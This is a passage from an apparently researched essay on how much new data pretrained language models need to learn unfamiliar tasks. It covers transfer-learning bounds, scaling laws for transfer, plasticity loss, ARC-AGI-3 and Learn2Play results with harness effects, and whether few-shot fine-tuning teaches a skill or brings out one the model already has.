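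Both terms depend on the training tasks covering the new one. The training inputs must vary in every direction that the new task's inputs do, and the training tasks must together use all k features. Without conditions like these, more examples of the same tasks may not help. Du and colleagues note that if we assume only that all tasks come at random from one source, then in some cases the first term shrinks only as the number of tasks grows, however many examples each task has.

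Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extend the analysis to other kinds of task and put coverage into the formula as a number, ν. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the error on the new task is at most

(1/ν) × √((C_H + t × C_F)/(nt)) + √(C_F/m)

C_H measures the complexity of the shared representation and C_F that of the task-specific part. There are t training tasks with n examples each, and the new task has m examples. Increasing m shrinks only the second term.

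Suppose a representation has room for an object's colour, shape and size, but every training task depends only on colour or shape. A representation that records colour and shape correctly but has noise in place of size will do as well on these tasks as the correct one, so training on them can't distinguish the two. With the noisy representation, the learner will fail on a new task that depends on size, however many examples we provide, because it uses them to fit only the small task-specific part. It could also retrain the shared part to learn about size, but it would then need some of the extra examples that pretraining was supposed to make unnecessary.

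In this example ν is zero, and the bound becomes infinite. The bound also rises when only a few training tasks depend on a feature. If 100 training tasks each depend on one feature and divide evenly among the three, ν is about a third. If only one of the 100 depends on size, ν is about 0.01, and the bound requires roughly 1,100 times as many examples per training task to guarantee the same accuracy. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real learners may need far fewer examples, but it shows why the total number of tokens in a corpus is a poor guide to which skills a model trained on it can later learn from few examples.

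The condition also sharpens the argument that missing data will hold AI back. Reed's example is the lack of an archive of negotiations with the Houthis. That lack matters less for a pretrained model if accounts of other negotiations already contain everything such a negotiation requires, but it matters a great deal if some essential part appears nowhere. The theorems don't show which is true because they assume the list of features is known, and nobody can write that list for a real skill.

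### Measuring the saving

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much data pretraining replaced in one case. They trained some models from scratch on Python code. They pretrained others on English text, or on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, before fine-tuning them on Python. They defined the "effective data transferred", D_T, as the extra Python code that a model of the same size, trained from scratch, would have needed to predict Python as well as the pretrained model did.

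As long as Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

D_T = c × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. The fitted constants were:

| Pretraining data | c | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

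Take a model with 40 million parameters, pretrained on text and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python:

1. 300,000^0.18 is about 9.7.
2. 40,000,000^0.38 is about 774.
3. D_T is therefore 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 142 million characters.
4. Dividing by 300,000 gives about 475, so pretraining was worth 475 times as much Python as the model actually received.

The paper's illustration of the same case gives a factor of about 1,000, so the formula is accurate to within about a factor of two here. With the mixed pretraining data, it gives a factor of about 1,800.

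The full count includes the pretraining corpus, which held 24 billion characters of text, about 170 times the 142 million characters of Python that it replaced. If Python were the only thing anyone wanted from the model, pretraining on text would have been a very wasteful way to teach it. Pretraining would save data overall only after about 170 tasks with savings of this size. But the text already existed, and for many tasks nobody could collect 142 million characters.

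Hernandez and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from Python that had slipped into the "English" corpus. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models performed about as well as the researchers would expect if 0.3% of the text had been Python. When the researchers deliberately added that much Python, the effective amount of Python rose 4.5-fold. It should only have doubled if hidden Python had explained the original result, so they concluded that most of the benefit came from the English text.

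Hernandez and colleagues also used the formula to suggest why a model of GPT-3's size could learn from a handful of examples. With almost no Python to learn from, such a model would match one trained from scratch on 370 million characters of Python, and another 300 characters of examples would multiply that figure by 2.8. They call the estimate speculative because they assumed that the formula holds for models about a hundred times larger than those they tested, and they treated examples in the input as if they were fine-tuning data.

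These are now historical measurements, on one target language and with models that are tiny by current standards. Later studies confirm that pretraining saves data, but the size of the saving, and what it depends on, vary a lot. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on very small samples from five datasets and fitted a different formula:

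L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

L is the loss on the new data, p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is again the irreducible part of the loss. G, the "transfer gap", is what remains inside the brackets after unlimited pretraining, so it plays much the same role as incomplete coverage in the theory.

The gap was largest, at 2.57, for biographies of people in an invented universe, and smallest, at 0.17, for recent mathematics papers. Barnett's fitted values imply that, after the model's 143,000 steps of pretraining, unlimited further pretraining would remove only about 2% of the loss above E for the biographies, while doubling the fine-tuning data would remove 8%. For the mathematics papers, the figures are 20% and 4%. Whether more pretraining or more fine-tuning data would help the same model more could therefore depend on the subject.

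G is a rough measure, though. The genome of a house cat is hardly similar to English prose, yet its gap was only 0.55. Barnett suggests that the sequence contains little that a model could learn.

The effect of model size isn't settled either. In the Python experiments, larger models gained more from pretraining. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) fits a similar law to models that analyze heart traces. Pretraining reduced the data needed for all six tasks, especially those closest to the pretraining task. But it tended to save relatively more data for the smaller models.

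### When pretraining stops helping

Pretraining matters less as data for the new task accumulates. In the 40-million-parameter example, ten times as much Python would cut the multiplier from 475 to 72. Hernandez and colleagues found that pretraining sometimes did harm, which the formula cannot represent because D_T is always positive. Given more than about 100 million characters of Python, their smallest models (about a million parameters) did better when trained from scratch. The small pretrained models did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data that a model of their size could make good use of.

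Hernandez and colleagues called this "ossification", suggesting that pretraining had made the weights too hard to change. They hadn't tuned the training settings much, and warned that large models might behave differently. In *ATLAS*, a larger study of human languages, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments and also found that training from scratch can beat fine-tuning a multilingual model if a developer uses enough computation on one language. They identified how much computation this takes.

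They also measured how much a second language helps when a model trains on two at once. On their scale, zero means the second language neither helps nor interferes. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, although some closely related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, did help each other. Training on more tasks can therefore hurt performance, because the tasks share a model's limited capacity. Baxter's formula leaves this effect out. Longpre and colleagues found that adding languages hurts performance less in larger models.

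More pretraining can also make a model worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, even though it had been better before fine-tuning. The larger OLMo-7B showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens.

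Springer and colleagues give an explanation other than ossification. They pretrained small models for different lengths of time, then added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights. The noise worsened predictions more in models that had trained longer. They conclude that long pretraining makes the weights more fragile, so that fine-tuning destroys more of what the model learned in pretraining.

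In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested directly whether models get worse at learning something new. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how fast it improved.

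At first, more training on the other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese faster, as the theory of shared representations would suggest. The gain was small, at just over 1.5% for the largest model. With further training, every model eventually began to get slower. This happened right after the first cycle for the smallest models, and after the seventh for a model with 83 million parameters, which by then had trained on about 280 billion tokens, or about 3,400 per parameter.

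Larger models lasted longer, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. For comparison, Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. The effect is therefore worth checking in commercial models, although an estimate for a model 25 times larger than any in the experiment would be little more than a guess.

Pretraining can still be worthwhile when new data is scarce, which is the case that matters for learning quickly, but m can't be worked out from P. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) changed only weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during pretraining. Models pretrained with stronger weight decay gained more from later fine-tuning, and some overtook models that had scored better beforehand. A developer who chooses pretraining settings by how well the model predicts text may therefore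 end up with a model that needs more data for each new skill.

### Learning how to learn from examples

In all of these experiments, training still had to adjust some weights for the new task. In-context learning changes no weights, and it is less obvious how pretraining could produce it. One explanation is that a model can learn a procedure for learning the same way it learns anything else.

Suppose that every training sequence contains a few examples of a different, newly invented task, followed by a question about it. Memorizing the answers doesn't help much, because the tasks don't repeat. The model can only lower its error across sequences by working out each task's rule from the examples, so training strengthens the computations that do this. After training, the model can adapt to a new task with its weights fixed, through its internal activity as it reads the examples.

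Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, showed the difference this training makes. They put 32 labelled items from two categories in a network's input and had it classify items it hadn't seen. A network with no earlier practice on such tasks couldn't use the examples at all, and had to learn the categories slowly through changes to its weights. A network that had first trained on many similar tasks could solve new ones with its weights frozen.

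The learned procedure carries assumptions from those tasks. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write about 10,000 problems about predicting one quantity from another. About three-quarters of the relationships were straight lines, mostly rising ones. A network trained on these problems then learned new relationships without changing its weights. Its average error was 0.53 on rising lines and 0.93 on falling ones, and people also find rising lines easier. Much of the network's speed came from its bias toward the kinds of relationships common in its training, which helps only when new tasks resemble the old ones.

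Variety in training also affects whether a general procedure develops. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that, across several kinds of task, a model trained on few tasks behaves as if it were choosing among the ones it has memorized, but with more variety it starts to work out new ones. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds a sharp transition between these two behaviors, at a level of variety that doesn't depend on which tasks the model will face later.

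The range of training tasks matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), each task corresponds to a direction, or a point on a sphere, and the training tasks all come from a cap around one pole. Models trained on a narrow cap failed outside it. Once the cap extended about 120 degrees from the pole, models could also handle tasks near the opposite pole, where they had never trained. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise finds that varied training can prepare a model for tasks it could not have encountered there.

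These results are more encouraging than Baxter's guarantee, which covers only new tasks from the same source as the old ones. They are still compatible with the coverage condition, since a new task can combine familiar features in a way that no training task did. But the experiments used simple artificial tasks, mostly linear ones, and the researchers knew the full range of possible tasks in advance. Nobody knows that range for the text that language models read, so only tests on unfamiliar tasks can show how far the models' learned procedure extends.

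## How few examples does a pretrained model need in an unfamiliar task?

In 2026, two groups of researchers invented games that a model's training shouldn't have covered, and had both people and models play them.

The better-known set is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. In each game, players see a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or select a cell. They are told only that this is a game and that the goal is to win, so they have to discover what each action does, what counts as winning and how to achieve it. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

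*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games designed to limit the use of prior knowledge. The games rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or recognizable pictures, so a player can't benefit from knowing what a key or a ladder is for, as people did in Dubey and colleagues' platform game. The designers also checked that the games differed from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

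Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 others and keeps the remaining 55 for a competition. Keeping games secret prevents a model from memorizing their solutions, but a developer could still train it on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with the two earlier versions of the test, intentionally or not. When ARC Prize gave Google's Gemini 3 puzzles from the second version, the model used the test's number code for colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. Such training moves experience out of the marginal count, m, and into pretraining or post-training, where outsiders can't see it.

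### How the test counts experience

ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the model's number of actions with a human baseline:

credit for a level = (h/a)²

Here h is the baseline and a is the number of actions the model takes. A model that matches the baseline gets full credit. One that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many, the point at which ARC Prize stops the run, gets 4%. Later levels carry more weight. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus on that level, but no game can score above 100%.

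Only moves in the game count as actions, however long a model thinks between them. The number of actions is a rough measure of m, though it includes the moves a player would need even if they already knew all the rules. m is fairly large when measured in tokens. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, and OpenAI's models read about one token per cell, so a game that lasts 300 actions supplies roughly 1.2 million tokens. A person sees the same pictures, but we don't usually measure what people see in words or tokens.

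The overall score doesn't show how much experience a model needs. A model that solved every level with twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25% because it learns slowly. Another model could get the same score by matching the baseline on levels worth a quarter of the credit and failing the rest, which would mean it learns as fast as people in some games and not at all in others.

### Who sets the human baseline?

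Nearly 500 members of the public played the games at a test centre in San Francisco. They had the same information as the models and one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished it, so the test favours games that suit people.

The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. This matters because many attempts failed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players finished only 145 of their 342 attempts (42%) at the public games. All ten players of one game finished it, but only two of the 14 players of another did. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least some people can solve each game.

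According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in making this point because it was explaining its own low score, but the completion figures also suggest that a typical player would score well below 100%.

Another weakness is that the baseline for a hard level may come from only two or three people. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's result as the baseline. It switched to the median after finding a game in which an unlucky early choice could make the lowest number of actions unreachable, however well someone played afterwards. The switch and a small change to the cap on each level's score together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

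Payment may have biased the baseline the other way. Participants got $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for solving it in fewer actions, so they had little reason to think before each move. The models didn't know how ARC Prize would score them either, but they had no reason to hurry. People who were trying to save actions might have set a baseline that was harder to beat.

### From below 1% to 100% in nine months

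When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, ARC Prize reported scores for four leading models, none above 0.5%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the verified record in July was 7.78%, held by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Soon afterwards, The Decoder reported 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its memory, tools and instructions while it works.

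| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's own | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's own | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's own ("Standard") | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | With OpenAI's memory features ("Provider Adapter") | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | With OpenAI's memory features | 100% |

The December score comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that year's competition results. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%, using a system that anyone can download and run offline. The same team had won a small preview contest in 2025 with 12.58%. Competition entrants build their systems for these games, so their scores are weaker evidence of how a general-purpose model copes with something unfamiliar.

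### What the harness changes

In the July tests, ARC Prize's harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also removed the oldest part. At about one character per cell, the record could hold only around 40 pictures of the grid.

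OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old material when space runs out. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as many tokens. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepted such settings as long as the developer made them available to every customer and hadn't designed them for ARC-AGI-3. But he saw "a potential parity issue" when different companies' models run with different settings.

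ARC Prize has since reported both kinds of result. In its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter lets it use its developer's own methods for preserving reasoning and summarizing old material. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks:

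| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, more thinking generally helped Astra a great deal, although it did better with no extra reasoning than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, more thinking made almost no difference. This is probably because Astra used much of its extra thinking in the Standard harness to recover conclusions it had already reached. In games it solved both ways, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

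A score near 100% required both the better model and the better memory. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the software, but the Provider Adapter contains no information about the games. It only preserves what the model has found out. GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction when it scored 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the ones Astra faced.

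Other harnesses do add knowledge. A team at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game. On yet another, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and use it to plan. They report a score of about 99% on the public games, but ARC Prize hasn't verified it. When a game scored below 80, they also reran it with a second model and kept the better result, whereas people had only one attempt. A strict count would include the work that designers put into such a harness, because it is a form of preparation.

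The marginal count, m, therefore depends on the harness as well as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with one harness and 38.3% with another, using the same weights and pretraining, so the first score alone would have been a badly misleading measure of how much experience the model needs. A poor result with one harness sets only an upper limit on m, because a better harness may let the same model learn from much less experience.

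### Learning quickly or not at all

ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. Programs that try one option after another do need many more, but the leading models showed what ARC Prize calls a "more binary-like pattern". Once a model has worked out how a game operates, it usually finishes in about as many actions as people take.

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It kept notes in a shorthand it invented for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned next. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game, including a maze solver that it later extended with rules for combat and moving guards. People in the study had no notepad or computer, so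 this second test isn't a fair comparison with them.

If the pattern is as binary as ARC Prize suggests, an average value of m would be misleading. In games a model solves, m is at or below the human figure. In the others, the run ends at five times the baseline, so we can't tell whether the model needed ten times as much experience or would never have succeeded. The rise from below 1% to nearly 100% would then mostly reflect a growing share of games that models can solve at all, with little change in how efficiently they play those games.

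ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence, because its games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals. But Astra's score shows that pretrained models don't always need far more experience than people to learn something unfamiliar.

### Twenty games with strange rules

The second set of games, *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a player improves over several attempts. It has 20 text games with hidden rules that often contradict common sense. In one, a player earns a promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, while hard work achieves nothing. Each player gets five rounds of a game, or ten for the five hardest games. Players can use what happened in earlier rounds, but the models' weights don't change.

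Li and colleagues ran each model three times on every game and recruited between 21 and 30 college students per game. In most games, a score of 100 equals the best result known to be possible. The table shows the average of each player's best round, the average over all rounds, and the learning slope (points gained per round). OpenCode and Claude Code are general-purpose harnesses designed mainly for programming.

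| Player | Peak | Mean | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.22 |
| Top three people in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | 5.54 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.88 |
| Top five people in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.62 |
| Claude Opus 5, no memory of earlier rounds | 53.4 | 36.6 | −1.08 |
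| All the people | 43.6 | 31.2 | 2.72 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 1.83 |

Li and colleagues emphasize that the best people reach higher peaks than any model. This is true, but they picked the person with the highest peak separately for each game, so the "best person" could be 20 different people. Selecting this way also rewards luck. If 25 equally good players had peaks that varied by chance around 43.6, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the luckiest would be expected to reach about 83. The models had no such advantage, because Li and colleagues averaged each model's peaks over its three runs.

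Opus 5.5's peak and slope are both nearly twice those of the full group of participants. Its mean score is also higher than that of the best person in each game. The people selected for having one very good round have the steepest slope, but selecting this way tends to favour players who started badly and improved.

The models had some advantages over the students. In OpenCode they could write and run programs, which the students weren't allowed to do. In a game about predicting the output of an unknown machine, Claude Opus 5 used equation-solving code to work out the machine's rules. The two best human players made 40 and 17 test measurements in the first round and almost none by the fourth, perhaps because they were confident or bored. The students earned bonuses for the highest scores, but a model doesn't need an incentive to keep testing.

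Claude Opus 5 without memory started every round from nothing and didn't improve, yet its peak was still ten points above the average person's. Much of a high peak therefore comes from reasoning within a single round or from having several tries. The slope is better evidence of learning between rounds, and the versions with memory clearly do better on it.

### Where the models learn badly

The harness had a large effect here too. Moving GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenCode to Codex, OpenAI's own harness, raised its peak from 57.0 to 74.3 and its slope from 3.71 to 5.66. Li and colleagues suggest that developers train models with their own harnesses and adapt those harnesses to the models. They didn't report results for Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, so the best model they tested may not have had its best harness.

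They also compared ways of remembering earlier rounds. With Kimi K3, keeping the full record gave a higher peak and a steeper slope than any method that turned the record into lessons or rules. Written rules can be wrong. In a game about making gems, after one combination failed, a rule-writing method produced a rule against a whole class of untried combinations. With Claude Opus 5, however, two of the methods that used lessons reached higher peaks than the full record did.

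A model can draw the same kind of hasty conclusion on its own. After a failed attempt in the gem game, Claude Opus 5 decided never to combine gems of a certain level and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points, when 791 were possible. Li and colleagues found that the top three people changed their play more from one round to the next than the models did, with an average similarity between successive rounds of 0.54 compared with 0.66. After a setback, those people set a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the models. The human figure is based on only 39 setbacks, so it is weak evidence of a difference.

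In half of the games, the characters, objects or layouts change between rounds but the rules stay the same. Li and colleagues compared these games with fixed versions. The changes reduced Claude Opus 5's slope from 4.10 to 3.51, but they cut the weaker Claude Sonnet 5's slope from 4.90 to 2.23. Sonnet 5 had apparently learned more about the particular situation than about the rule. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, one run of GPT-5 Mini always served the first dish on the menu, even after the king had rejected dishes in that position.

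### Practice that doesn't change behaviour

People learned from practice more reliably than language agents did in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, August 2026). In the study, 32 students played Four in a Row, a small version of Othello, or a game about trapping a cat. Each game has an obvious strategy that often fails. Beginners at Othello, for example, like to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them with few good moves later.

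The students got better at avoiding such traps, usually within their first ten games. All 12 who played Four in a Row chose the best move more often by the end, according to a program that can solve the game, and all nine who played the cat game got better at closing off escape routes. Guo and colleagues also tested four kinds of agent that store lessons from earlier games. These agents sometimes improved and then got worse. One had collected a very long set of strategy notes by its fiftieth game of Four in a Row, but it still misjudged where a piece would land and wrongly announced a winning move.

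This shows that writing down a lesson doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it, but not that pretrained models can't learn from practice. Two of the four methods, EvoTest and ReasoningBank, also appear in Learn2Play Bench, where Claude Opus 5 improved only about half as fast with them as it did in OpenCode. The games are also well known, so pretraining had probably already covered the strategies. The students' median win rate rose only from 0% to 10% in Four in a Row, and stayed at 0% in Othello and 20% in the cat game.

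### Using computation in place of examples

A model can also learn more from each example by spending more computation on it. In November 2026, Lee, Zhang and colleagues tested a way to do this in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*. As a language model reads, it stores a set of numbers for each token and uses them to predict later tokens. Lee and colleagues' model pauses after every 256 tokens to process them again and improve the stored numbers. They call this pause "sleep". N is the total number of times the model processes each token, so a model with N = 1 never sleeps. The weights stay the same throughout.

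The test used software projects begun in 2025, after the cut-off for the models' training data. A model without sleep read 16,000 tokens of a project and then predicted the next 256. A model with N = 2 predicted them equally well after reading about 7,600 tokens, 2.10 times fewer. A model with N = 4 needed about 6,700, or 2.39 times fewer.

Sleep also helped in a task where pretraining couldn't supply the labels. The models had to sort film reviews into positive and negative, with the two groups labeled "foo" and "bar" in the examples. The model without sleep gained less and less from additional examples, while those with sleep kept improving. N = 4 wasn't always better than N = 2.

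The saving requires about N times as much computation in training, and the model takes about N times as long to read a prompt before it starts to answer. Writing the answer is only slightly slower, by 2.6% with N = 2 and 7.6% with N = 4. Lee and colleagues gave every model the same amount of training text but not the same amount of computation, so the experiment doesn't show whether a developer would do better to spend the extra computation on a larger model, which would also learn faster from its input. Returns also fall quickly, since going from N = 2 to N = 4 doubles the computation but reduces the amount the model must read by only another 12%.

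The models with sleep were worse than the ordinary model at predicting the first 256 tokens, before they had slept. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models with sleep depend less on knowledge stored in their weights and more on what they have just read. The largest had 1.2 billion parameters, so the size of the saving in a frontier model is unknown.

The ARC-AGI-3 score excludes this kind of spending because thinking between moves doesn't count as an action. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra's run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra needed only about half as many actions as the people who completed the same levels, but its computation cost roughly 25 times as much per game as paying people.

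## Do a few examples teach a skill or bring out one already learned?

When a model masters a task after ten examples, the examples may have taught it the task or only shown it which of its existing abilities to use. If the model already had the ability, it learned most of the skill in pretraining, and the low marginal count, m, is weak evidence of how fast it learns. Tests with invented rules, such as ARC-AGI-3, are designed to exclude this possibility, but most skills that people care about appear somewhere in a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens.

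Suppose two developers each train a model on 10 trillion tokens. Model A's corpus includes 5 million tokens about the French Revolutionary calendar, while Model B's developer removed every mention of it. Each model can convert dates correctly after 20 worked examples, so m is 20 for both. The examples showed Model A which calendar the question was about and how to write the answer, while Model B learned from them that the year had twelve months of 30 days, with a few days left over.

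The difference matters when both models have to learn a newly invented calendar. Model B will probably need about 20 examples again. Model A might need 20 or 20,000, because its earlier test didn't show whether it could work out a calendar at all.

### Where elicitation ends

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call training elicitation when it makes a model more likely to do something it could already do in practice, and creation when it extends what the model can do. The words "in practice" are needed because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. The boundary depends on how many attempts someone can check. A solution that turns up once in a thousand attempts is within reach of someone who can check 10,000, but not someone who can check ten.

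Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. If training finds the best balance between reward and penalty, the odds of one answer against another become

new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Take a model that finds the right method once in 1,000 attempts, and give it a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. With β at 0.2, its success rate rises to about 13%. With β at 0.1, it rises to 96%, which looks like a new skill even though the model could already produce every one of those solutions. Had it found the method once in 10^30 attempts, the same training would have left it at practically zero. Li and Liu conclude that neither a higher score nor the type of training shows which of the two has happened.

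*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information the examples had to supply. If a model already holds 1,024 candidate rules, ten yes-or-no examples that each eliminate half of the remaining rules will identify the right one. A single example is enough if only the right rule predicts its answer.

Their measure, excess description length (EDL), compares how badly the model predicted each example before training on it with how badly the finished model predicts new ones:

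EDL = sum over all examples of (loss before training on the example − final loss on new examples)

A pure guess at a yes-or-no question has a loss of one bit. Suppose a model trains on 100 such questions and ends with a loss of 0.2 bits per question. If it guesses on the first three and its loss then drops straight to 0.2, its EDL is 3 × 0.8, or 2.4 bits. If it guesses on the first 50 before the same drop, its EDL is 40 bits. Models tend to learn more slowly when a skill has many separate parts. If a skill has 100 parts and each example shows one at random, it takes 519 examples on average for every part to appear at least once.

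These are toy models, and EDL can't distinguish the two calendar learners. Model B worked out the rule quickly from general knowledge, so its EDL would be about as low as Model A's. EDL measures how much the new data contributed, but not where the rest came from. Donoway and colleagues also warn that a hidden ability and an absent one can look identical before training, even though someone with few resources might be able to bring out the hidden one.

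### A thousand examples

The best-known early claim that a small amount of data can have a large effect comes from *LIMA* (2023). It fine-tuned LLaMA, the 65-billion-parameter version according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), on 1,000 prompts on varied subjects, with answers in the consistent style of a helpful assistant. Some examples came from question-and-answer forums, and the researchers wrote others themselves. *LIMA* proposes the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style to use with people.

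*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning one model on the *LIMA* examples and others on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either school mathematics or questions that take several steps to answer. The task-specific examples worked far better on those tasks. This is good evidence that examples that teach style don't bring out everything a model can do, but it isn't evidence that 1,000 examples taught the model mathematics, because they could have brought out what it had already learned.

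Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples of harder problems. They started with 59,029 questions, mostly mathematical, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each one. They discarded questions that either of two Qwen models (open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba) could already solve. From the rest, they chose 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning. Fine-tuning the larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

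The main test was the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students.

| Examples used for fine-tuning | AIME problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 11 |
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 15 |
| All 59,000 | 16 |

The model solved 17 problems when software added the word "Wait" to its reasoning to keep it from stopping too early. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already supplied the ability to reason and that fine-tuning "just activates it". Two of their results fit this explanation. Training on the other 58,000 examples as well raised the score by only one problem, and only 53.6% of the 1,000 reasoning traces reached a correct answer. If the model were learning the mathematics itself from these traces, wrong answers in nearly half of them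 ought to hurt its performance.

The case is incomplete, though, because more data may teach more. A DeepSeek model of the same size trained on 800,000 examples scored 72.6% on the same contest, compared with 50% for the model trained on 1,000. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantity, since the DeepSeek model's examples came from a different teacher model.

Muennighoff and colleagues also showed that their model scored higher the longer they let it think. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found the same pattern in models that had never trained on such examples, and attributed it mainly to the low scores models get when software cuts their reasoning short. That removes one reason for crediting the 1,000 examples, but it doesn't explain the rise from eight problems to 15.

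The figure of 1,000 also leaves out the teacher's training, much as BabyLM's word limit does. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) points out that this kind of fine-tuning depends on teacher models trained with reinforcement learning.

### One example

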